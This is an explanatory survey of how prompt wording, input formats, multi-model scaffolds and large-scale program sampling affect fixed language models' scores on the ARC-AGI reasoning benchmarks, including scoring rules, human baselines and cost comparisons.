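# Prompt optimisation and scaffolding for fixed language models on hard reasoning tasks

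## Fixed models, scaffolds and the ARC-AGI tests

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Prompt optimisation and scaffolding are two ways to get more correct answers from a model without changing its weights. Prompt optimisation changes the text given to the model. Scaffolding changes the software that calls the model, including how often it does so, whether it runs code the model writes, and which of several answers it submits.

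Scaffolding can have a large effect. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) gave 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, with its "thinking" mode switched off. The model solved 15.5% with one call per puzzle. With software that split the work into stages and tested the results, it solved 67.25%, at $0.62 a puzzle. The comparison is slightly uneven because the lower score allows one answer per puzzle and the higher score allows two. But if the second answer is no better than the first, it could at most double 15.5% to 31%, so at least 36 points of the gain would be due to the software.

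### What stays fixed and what changes

A fixed model has the same weights in all the conditions compared, though it may already have been trained extensively. After its initial training on text, DeepSeek V3.2 went through a good deal of general training, including reinforcement learning (training by reward). Moghe and Chin cannot rule out that public ARC puzzles leaked into its data, but both of their conditions start from the same weights, so any leak would be present in both.

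The prompt is the text the model receives in one call. It contains instructions, the puzzle and perhaps some worked examples or notes from earlier calls. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is the software that builds those prompts, runs the code the model writes, feeds back the results, stores notes and picks the final answer. Even a single call needs a few lines of code to write the puzzle out as text and read the reply, so "without a scaffold" normally means with a minimal one.

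A reasoning strategy is the plan that a scaffold imposes on the work, such as proposing a rule, testing it and revising it. The strategy can be written in the prompt, as instructions the model may or may not follow, or in code, which starts each step only after the previous one has finished.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the training on new examples, so the model that takes the test has different weights from the one the researchers started with. Test-time training changes the weights during the test itself, using the few solved examples that come with each puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit test-time training with the top scores of both 2024 and 2025 in *ARC Prize 2025*, their report on the 2025 public competition. That year's winner, a team called NVARC, reached 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set at about $0.20 a puzzle. The report uses the term "refinement loop"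 both for test-time training and for scaffolds that revise an answer using feedback. Both methods improve a candidate solution step by step against the same solved examples. Test-time training stores the improvement in the weights, while a scaffold stores it in text or code that anyone can read and another model could use.

### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle usually has about three demonstration pairs, each showing an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver must then produce the matching outputs for one or more test inputs. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which software usually represents as the digits 0 to 9.

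Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones, with 0 as the empty background:

```
            input     output
Pair A      2 0 0     0 0 0
            4 0 7     2 0 0
            0 0 0     4 0 7

Pair B      0 3 0     0 0 0
            0 0 0     0 0 0
            5 0 0     5 3 0

Test        8 0 1     ? ? ?
            0 9 0     ? ? ?
            6 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The rule that fits both pairs is that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom of the grid or another coloured cell. A solver who looks only at pair A might guess that the whole picture moves down one row. That guess reproduces pair A exactly but fails on pair B, because the 3 would stop in the middle row and the 5 would drop off the grid. Another guess that fits only pair B is that every coloured cell jumps to the bottom row. In pair A, this would put the 2 and the 4 on the same square. The correct rule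 turns the test input into an empty top row, then 8 0 0, then 6 9 1.

Scoring is by exact match, so every cell must be right. The second guess would have produced a grid that was empty except for 6 9 1 along the bottom, which would have scored zero even though eight of its nine cells were correct.

The demonstration pairs are what make ARC such a convenient place to study scaffolds. A model can write its proposed rule as a short program:

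```python
def transform(grid):
    height = len(grid)
    columns = [[c for c in col if c != 0] for col in zip(*grid)]
    columns = [[0] * (height - len(c)) + c for c in columns]
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The scaffold runs this program on the two demonstration inputs and compares the results with the known outputs. If they differ, it can report the wrong cells to the model and ask for another try. The check is legitimate because it doesn't use the answer to the test input, and it takes almost no compute. Most questions people ask language models come with no such check, which is one reason to be careful about applying ARC results to other work.

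A rule can pass the check and still be wrong. A program that sorts each column from the lowest digit to the highest also reproduces pairs A and B, but on the test input it wrongly puts the 6 above the 8. A person looking at coloured squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because colours have no obvious numerical order, but a model that reads digits might well. The official rules allow two attempts at each test input, so a solver that finds both the falling rule and the sorting rule can submit both answers and get credit if either is correct.

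### Why memorised knowledge was supposed to fail

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle therefore has its own rule, was written by hand, and gives too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and small-number arithmetic, which Chollet and colleagues say children typically have before the age of four. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses harder rules, with several steps in sequence or symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out from the puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version, that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one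 from ARC-AGI-2.

The design held up for about five years. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The Foundation nevertheless believes that the newest reasoning models have got around the design, by accident or on purpose. A developer can have a model generate millions of ARC-type puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this training, a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched digits to colours as ARC does (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, but not that it had seen the hidden puzzles, since the colour code is in every public copy of the data. The concern about extensive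 practice on similar puzzles does not depend on the model having seen the hidden ones.

This problem affects comparisons between two scaffolds on one fixed model less than comparisons between models, because the training history is the same for both scaffolds. But it makes any single high score less reliable as proof that the model reasoned about something new.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

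The third version, launched in March 2026, drops the demonstration pairs. It consists of 135 small turn-based games. On each turn the agent, meaning the model and the software that lets it act, sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, the available actions can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do or what counts as winning. The Foundation's launch instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only the form of the reply.

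The design rules require each game to have at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that random play sometimes completes, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. An agent has to explore, work out the mechanics, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games lack the ready-made check that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 supply, but an agent can build a substitute by predicting the result of an action and comparing the prediction with what happens.

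The score is called RHAE, for Relative Human Action Efficiency, and it rewards an agent for finishing levels in few actions. For one completed level it is

level score = min((human actions / agent actions)², 1.15)

where "human actions" is the baseline for that level. In its scoring rules ARC Prize defines the baseline as the median count among people playing the game for the first time, taking the slower of the two middle players when their number is even. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score 0.25. An agent that needs 19 gets about 1.11, and one that needs 18 has already hit the ceiling of 1.15. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* puts the square outside the minimum, which would raise the ceiling to about 1.32. The paper's own text and the scoring rules both give 1.15.)

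A game's score is then the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. For example, in a game with three levels, an agent might match the baseline on the first, take twice as many actions on the second and never finish the third. The level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, and the game score is (1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×0) / 6 = 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. A further cap stops fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. An agent that finishes the first four of five levels can score at most (1+2+3+4)/15, or 66.7%, however quick it was. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

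The formula counts only moves in the game as actions. Reasoning, running code and looking through old notes don't count, so a scaffold that lets a model think longer, or rehearse a plan in a simulator it has built, can raise the score without extra moves. The squaring also makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finishes every level of every game with three times the human number of actions scores 11%, but an agent that plays a few early levels efficiently and then gets stuck might score the same. In official runs, the Foundation stops an agent at five times the human count on each level, so the slowest possible finish scores 4%.

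### What the human scores mean

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is true, but readers can easily take it to mean that a typical person would score 100%. For ARC-AGI-2, it means that at least two testers solved each puzzle. The human figure for ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, is one person's score. Two people took the private test, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that the average ARC-AGI-2 tester scored about 53% or lower, based on a chart in the test's technical paper showing that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried the average semi-private puzzle solved it. The post also cites an independent study in which online crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, far below the 98% usually given as the human score.

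ARC-AGI-3 has much better data on human performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public, who played in person in San Francisco for about $130 plus $5 for each game solved. Every game was solved by at least two people. The report lists every play of the 25 public games, and these add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, compared with two of the fourteen who tried bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's RHAE on the public games at 48%.

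The baseline in the formula is the median player among those who finished the level, so on hard levels it reflects a select group rather than the average player. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to this median because one lucky run could set the standard for a whole level. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so an agent can now score 100% on a game despite scoring slightly below 1 on a level. For example, level scores of 1.15, 1.15 and 0.85 have a weighted average of exactly 1.

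### Three kinds of test set, and how to count attempts

ARC Prize's testing policy groups each version's tasks by who has seen them. Public tasks are open to everyone. Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to the companies whose models it tests, under agreements that the companies keep no data. It admits that some leakage is possible over time. ARC Prize shares private tasks with only a few trusted parties and uses them to decide the yearly competition. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each of its public evaluation, semi-private and private sets. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games.

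A public score is weaker evidence than a hidden one because the model may have trained on the puzzles, and the people who built the scaffold may have tuned it on them. The sets also differ in difficulty. The public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 are easier than the semi-private ones, so DeepSeek's 67.25% would probably be lower on the hidden set. The public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 are closely matched, and ARC Prize accepts a new result there only if the two scores are within 3 points of each other, compared with 10 points for ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers have given conflicting accounts. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. The testing policy, in a version that already cites results from September, describes them as harder than the semi-private set and allows a gap of 15 points. The later statement is backed by tests of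 many more models, but on either account public and semi-private ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to compare.

The number of tries matters as much as the task set. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved when a system may submit k answers, and the official rule for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 is pass@2. Best@k is looser, because the system plays through the entire test k times and the researchers keep its best result on each task. Suppose an agent plays three games twice, scoring 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 the first time and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 the second. Each run averages 0.5, but best@2 averages 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and reports 0.7. The agent is no better under best@2, and the researchers could only choose those results after seeing the scores. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how a system does on its first encounter with a game, so best@k scores on it are not comparable with single-run scores.

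ARC Prize scores each model on a single run, so the last digits of a score depend a fair amount on chance. By default, it gives the model no tools such as code execution.

### Top scores in December 2026

The most recent entry in ARC Prize's *Results*, its list of scores by model, dates from 20 November 2026. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the top score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has 94.2%, a difference of two puzzles out of 120. GPT-6.2 also has the top score on ARC-AGI-3, 100.00%.

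GPT-6.2's 100% is a score from the Provider Adapter, one of two harnesses in which ARC Prize tests ARC-AGI-3. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing a long conversation, while the Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company. The same model can score very differently in the two. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best semi-private score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the Foundation released on 4 December, gives the Astra version of GPT-6.2 a score of 70.3% in the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

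The competition runs separately, offline on the private sets, and entrants may train their own weights. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 91.25% and that the team Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

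## How the wording of a prompt and the form of the input change accuracy

For the same model and puzzle, the instructions may only name the task, or they may also suggest what to look for and set out a method. The prompt may include worked examples from other problems, ask for reasoning before the answer, or specify a format for the reply. The puzzle's grids can be given as text, a list of coordinates or a picture. All of these choices have changed scores in experiments, but some of the largest effects came from the software that reads the answers.

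### Asking for intermediate steps

The best-known change of wording is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before each question. Each example in the standard prompt consisted of a question and its answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt added the steps in between. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths word problems, the added steps raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more gained, and accuracy on one-step problems improved very little or fell.

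A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer at once, it must fit all the work into the computation before the answer begins, whereas writing steps first lets it use each result as input for the next step. Wei and colleagues asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted for the answer alone, and 9 when it first wrote the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

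Two control experiments support this account. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens without useful content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy stayed near the baseline in both. The dots test is weaker evidence because the model had probably never learned to calculate while writing dots.

Kojima and colleagues used no worked examples and added only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. With text-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy also varied with the exact phrase. On MultiArith, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports 57.5% for "Let's think" and 82.0% for a longer phrase found by automatic search, which a later section covers.

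The method of Kojima and colleagues needs a second call, which adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" so that software can extract the answer. They also tried other answer phrases, and some comparisons changed greatly. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with a second. Since guessing would get about half of these questions right, 12.7% probably means that the software couldn't read many of the replies. The arithmetic gain was real, because reasoning still raised accuracy on MultiArith from 22.7% to 79.3% with the second phrase.

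### Written reasoning on grid puzzles

Chain-of-thought prompts did much less for abstract puzzles. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, ran a larger comparison on 835 items from the public ARC-AGI-1 data. They used 14 models without special training in reasoning and allowed one answer per item. On average, every template that called for reasoning lowered the score:

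| Prompt | Average of 14 models | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 10.01% | 15.93% |
| Reason, then answer | 7.50% | 12.81% |
| Tree-of-Thought template | 6.99% | 11.98% |
| ReAct template | 6.23% | 11.50% |

The Tree-of-Thought and ReAct prompts were templates for a single reply, not the multi-call software those names usually refer to. The Tree-of-Thought template describes three imaginary experts who confer, and the ReAct template has headings for thoughts, actions and observations.

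To find out why reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy, Zheng and colleagues had models write irrelevant text before the answer instead, either Shakespeare's sonnets or a countdown. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer, so putting text between the demonstration pairs and the answer does some harm by itself. But on MiniARC, a set of puzzles with 5 by 5 grids, filler lowered accuracy less than reasoning did, so the reasoning must also have introduced errors.

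Many of those errors came from stating the rule. On two other sets of puzzles, models were better at applying a rule they were given than at working one out. Sometimes a model stated a wrong rule and still gave the right answer. In one puzzle, the rule was to keep the numbers that come after a 0. Llama 3.1 405B wrote a convoluted program that returned 89, 21, 53 and 40 when run, but it also gave the correct answer, 53, 40 and 93. A scaffold that submitted the program's output would have given a wrong answer to a puzzle the model had solved.

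Moghe and Chin got the opposite result with a later model. Enforced reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from 15.5% to 30%, in an experiment described in a later section. Zheng and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, which is about a year older and used only about 800 tokens per puzzle when it reasoned. Better training or more tokens for reasoning may explain the difference.

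### Models trained to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length without being prompted to. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on one such family, states that the model sets the length of its own reasoning. Users can now also control reasoning through a setting. OpenAI's models have an effort level that ranges from none to max, according to *Exstill* (2026), and Google's Gemini has a thinking level.

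The reasoning effort setting can have a large effect on accuracy. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reprints ARC Prize's scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set, with two attempts per puzzle. The model scored 43.3% at "high" effort, costing $1.39 per puzzle, and 52.9% at "x-high", costing $1.90. Such models already reason step by step, so adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt probably helps far less than it did in 2022.

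The first reasoning models had little advantage on small grids. When Zheng and colleagues tested two models on MiniARC, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 28.86%, and DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, scored 27.52%, a difference of two puzzles out of 149. Across three test sets, R1 used about 13 times as many tokens as V3. But this result is from early 2025, and reasoning models now reach 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

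### How much of the spread comes from grading

Scores can also change when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from Meta. A format's performance with one model only weakly predicted its performance with another.

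Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this spread comes from grading. They tried 12 templates with the same content on seven models. For multiple-choice tests, the usual software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of grading a written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a science quiz unrelated to ARC-AGI, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% with this method, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model compared Gemma's written replies with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. This comparison changes more than the grading, because the model also writes its answer out. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, the ordinary software already recognised different ways of writing the same result, and the two methods showed similarly little spread.

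Average accuracy can stay stable across prompts even when accuracy on individual questions changes. People graded Gemma 2's replies to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For only 52% of the questions was the reply right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning. They asked it all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" changed accuracy on some questions by more than 60 points, in both directions, but the overall difference was not significant.

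In the same study, removing an instruction on how to format the answer had a clearer effect, but only when GPT-4o had to get a question right in all 100 runs for it to count. The share of questions that met this standard fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in most runs fell by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

ARC's exact-match scoring leaves less room for disputes over grading, but software still has to find the grid in the reply. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested open reasoning models on 1,600 new ARC-type puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Their parser takes the last block of bracketed rows in a reply, accepts spaces or commas between the digits, and looks for nested lists if it finds no such block. With a stricter parser, a new prompt could lower the score just by changing the punctuation in the model's replies.

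### Writing a grid as text or as an image

The test grid from the invented puzzle in the previous section could appear in a prompt in any of these forms:

```
CSV        Nested list     Coloured cells only (row, column)
8,0,1      [[8,0,1],       (0,0)=8   (0,2)=1
0,9,0       [0,9,0],       (1,1)=9
6,0,0       [6,0,0]]       (2,0)=6
```

Writing a grid as text row by row keeps horizontal neighbours together but separates vertical ones. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it are 30 positions apart. A list of coordinates is short when the grid is mostly empty, but the model has to reconstruct the layout from it. Length matters because a puzzle with three demonstration pairs and a test input contains 6,300 cells if every grid is 30 by 30.

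Land compared nine text formats while developing a solver for ARC-AGI-2 and found that CSV (digits separated by commas) worked best. A poor choice of format lowered performance by about 10%, and coordinate lists lowered it much more. These tests used earlier models than the final solver, and the paper doesn't report scores for individual formats. Good results are possible without CSV. Mondorf and colleagues used bracketed rows, and their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of test grids right, averaged over three runs.

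An image preserves both directions at once. Land found that slightly distorted pictures of the grids worked better than exact ones. The proposed explanation is that models read an exact picture cell by cell, like a table, but look for shapes and symmetries in a rough one. The paper reports no scores for this comparison either. A prompt can also combine forms. Ryan Greenblatt's prompt, discussed at the start of the next section, included an image and several text versions of each grid.

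### A solver that mixes text, images and code

Land's solver collects up to 29 candidate answers per test input from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Preview and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from CSV text, ten from images and eleven from programs that the models write. The solver begins with eight text and code candidates and stops if they agree strongly.

It then puts all the candidates, with their reasoning and programs, into one long prompt, and GPT-5.2 picks the two most likely answers. Three copies of GPT-5.2 do this separately. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one, and the two grids with the most points become the official attempts.

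| System | Test set | Score, two attempts | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's solver | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Land's solver | ARC-AGI-2 public | 76.1% | $19.69 |
| Land's solver | ARC-AGI-1 semi-private | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.2, x-high effort | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 |

The solver had the highest verified ARC-AGI-2 score when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. It beat GPT-5.2 at x-high effort by 20 points but cost about 20 times as much. Because it used three models, the gain doesn't show how much scaffolding helped any one of them. Land tuned the solver on the public puzzles, so the semi-private score is the better guide, even though ARC Prize's privacy settings kept the models from running their code during that test. The semi-private test cost more, probably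 because the solver had to repeat failed calls to OpenAI's service.

On the public set, 130 test inputs received all 29 candidates. Only image input produced a correct answer for six of them, only code for seven and only text for two. The final selection missed the correct answer for two of the six that only images solved. These counts overstate the benefit of mixing forms of input, because models vary from run to run. If Land had split 29 identical text runs into three groups, each group would probably have solved a few puzzles that the others missed.

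Results on some individual puzzles are more convincing. In one puzzle, the rule magnifies a small region. Seven of ten image candidates solved it, compared with one of eight text candidates and none of eleven code candidates. Only code candidates solved another puzzle, which involves tracing edges.

The selection step also helped. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 public test inputs, and the solver got 128 right. That was seven more than it would have got by submitting the two most common answers, not counting one extra success in which GPT-5.2 combined parts of several wrong candidates. In one of the seven, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, 8 agreed on another, and only one candidate was right. Selection accounted for 13% of the total cost.

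### Prescriptive prompts on the hardest puzzles

The solver's text prompt is very short. It explains that digits stand for colours and tells the model to infer the rule, apply it, and return an explanation and a grid. Land had tried much more detailed prompts. Some told the model to identify the objects, then describe the transformation, then apply it. Others named the stages of reasoning, suggested looking for symmetry or rotation, or required the answer in JSON, a strict data format. Land also tried having one call write a hint for the next. On the hardest puzzles, according to the paper, "the more prescriptive the prompt, the worse the system performed".

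The paper gives no scores for these comparisons and doesn't state how many runs they involved or which puzzles counted as hardest, so the finding is a developer's observation. It also concerns instructions on how to reason, not requests to reason more, such as the prompt that four of the eight text candidates use to push GPT-5.2 to think for longer.

Land offers two explanations. One is that the model puts effort into following the template that would otherwise go into the puzzle. The other is that a template narrows the range of hypotheses, so that many candidates make the same mistake. The first should lower the accuracy of a single attempt, but the second could leave that accuracy unchanged and still lower the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. For example, if each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct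 answer on 89% of puzzles (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a template makes all ten attempts follow the same idea without changing their individual accuracy, that figure falls to 20%.

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that reduced variety between candidate answers does not fully explain why templates lower accuracy. Their templates lowered accuracy even with only one answer per puzzle, when variety between candidates can't matter. But their models had no training in long reasoning, and GPT-5.2 may react differently.

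A controlled test could separate the two explanations by running one model at a fixed effort setting, many times per puzzle, with four prompts:

- Land's short prompt
- the short prompt with one reasoning template, the same in every run
- the short prompt with a different template in each run
- the short prompt with an equally long set of instructions that have nothing to do with solving the puzzle

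If narrowing is the cause, using different templates should recover most of the lost puzzles. Different templates won't help if following instructions itself lowers accuracy, and the irrelevant instructions should then lower it by a similar amount. The researchers would need to record the accuracy of single attempts, the number of different grids per puzzle and how often at least one attempt was right. They would also need a lenient answer parser, puzzles that nobody had used to tune the prompts, and separate runs to identify the hard puzzles. If they chose puzzles that the short prompt had failed in the same runs used for the comparison, the other prompts would look better by chance.

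## Sampling many programs and choosing among them

A scaffold can call a model many times on one puzzle and submit only the most promising answers. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, built a well-known early example in about six days in June 2024. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and software ran them and chose the answers. Current models score far higher, but the system is a clear example of how sampling can help a weak solver.

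### How the system worked

The prompt showed every grid both as an image and as text. GPT-4o needed the text because it read pictures of grids badly. It could not extract the cell colours from grids larger than 12 by 12, and it was poor even at 8 by 8. When input and output had the same size, the text labelled each cell with a spreadsheet-style position and grouped cells of one colour into connected shapes. It also gave each shape as if it sat in the top left corner, which made identical shapes easier to match. One version listed the cells that changed. For pair A of the invented puzzle in the first section, part of the text might look like this:

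```
Shapes     2: A1     4: A2     7: C2
Changes    2 to 0 at A1     4 to 2 at A2     7 to 0 at C2
           0 to 4 at A3     0 to 7 at C3
```

The prompt also contained several solved puzzles (a "few-shot" prompt). For each, Greenblatt wrote careful reasoning about the rule and then how to code it, followed by the program. One set of examples was for puzzles in which the grid changes size, and another was for the rest. The whole prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens long. GPT-4o followed the examples only loosely and wrote much shorter reasoning, so Greenblatt suspects that writing them so carefully helped only a little.

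GPT-4o wrote 5,120 programs per puzzle from four versions of this prompt, and the software checked each one against the demonstration pairs. If fewer than 32 programs fitted every pair, the software picked the 12 failed programs whose outputs came closest, measured mainly by the number of wrong cells. It then showed GPT-4o what each program had produced and asked for corrected versions. This gave about 3,000 more programs, with the most tries going to the closest candidates. Each program was revised only once, whereas the later solvers described in the next section evolve programs over several generations.

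Finally, every program that fitted all the demonstration pairs ran on the test input, and the three most common output grids became the answers. If there were fewer than three different grids, the vote also included programs that nearly fitted the pairs, with more weight for the closer ones. The software rejected any grid identical to the test input, because no ARC rule leaves a grid unchanged, yet a program that does nothing often gets most cells right.

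### Scores, cost and the earlier record

The system solved 50% of 100 puzzles drawn at random from the public evaluation set, with three attempts per puzzle. It solved 48% with two attempts, the number ARC Prize allows. The standard error is about 5 percentage points. Greenblatt had tuned the system on other puzzles, including a separate 100 from the same public set.

ARC Prize then opened ARC-AGI-Pub, a leaderboard for systems that need internet access, with a spending limit of $10,000. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt and one attempt scored 9% and 5%. Even if a second attempt had doubled GPT-4o's 5%, the scaffold would have added 33 points on the semi-private set.

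The public score may have dropped from 48% to 42% because the official run used fewer samples. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that this run sampled 2,048 programs per puzzle. The semi-private score was 43%, close to the public 42%, which suggests that the result did not depend on GPT-4o having seen public puzzles in training. By contrast, the winning program from the 2020 competition, which used no language model, fell from 39% on the public set to 17% on the semi-private one.

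Greenblatt put the cost of the project at around $40,000, apparently all of it for calls to GPT-4o. This includes experiments during development, so a single run cost less. He also estimated that the system used over 1,000 times as much compute per puzzle as earlier work.

The title's claim of "SoTA", or state of the art, was a mistake. Greenblatt compared his 50% with an earlier record of 34%, held by a team called MindsAI. But as Melanie Mitchell explains in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the 34% came from the private set and his score came from the public one. A reader pointed out that MindsAI had scored 52% on public puzzles. Greenblatt agreed and wrote that he would not have claimed the record had he known. MindsAI also fine-tuned its model, both beforehand and on each new puzzle, so the comparison was not between two scaffolds on a fixed model.

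### What each part added

Greenblatt measured the system in stages on the public evaluation puzzles, again with three attempts:

| Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 from the first prompt, with plain text grids | 25% |
| 1,024 after adding cell positions and separate prompts by grid size | 27% |
| 1,024 from a variant of that prompt | 28% |
| 1,024 after adding the list of changed cells | 30% |
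| 2,048 from that last prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 from all four prompts | 37% |
| The same 5,120 plus about 3,000 revisions | 50% |

On 100 puzzles, each percentage point is one puzzle, so the small differences between prompts could be due to chance. The worked examples also changed between prompts, so the better grid text may not account for all of the five-point gain.

Accuracy rose by about 3 points each time the number of programs doubled. At that rate, reaching 50% without revision would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the first. Using the 3,000 revision calls to generate new programs instead would have added only about 2 points, compared with the 13 that revision added. Revision added 6 points on the easier public training puzzles, because there were fewer failures to fix. It fixed about a fifth of the failures in both sets of puzzles.

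### Why many samples help

Suppose GPT-4o has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a correct program for some puzzle on each call. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one correct program in 5,000 calls is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. For a puzzle with a 1 in 10,000 chance per call, the chance is 39%.

This probably also explains the steady gain per doubling. Sampling is likely to produce a correct program for a puzzle once the number of samples reaches roughly one divided by the puzzle's success rate. If about as many puzzles have rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on, each doubling adds a similar number of puzzles. The trend has to flatten eventually, since no score can pass 100%.

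*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found similar growth in mathematics and programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, counting a problem as solved if at least one sample was correct. The Pythia models, an older family that may have seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 samples. Sampling can't help if the success rate is zero, or so low that a correct answer would take an impractical number of samples.

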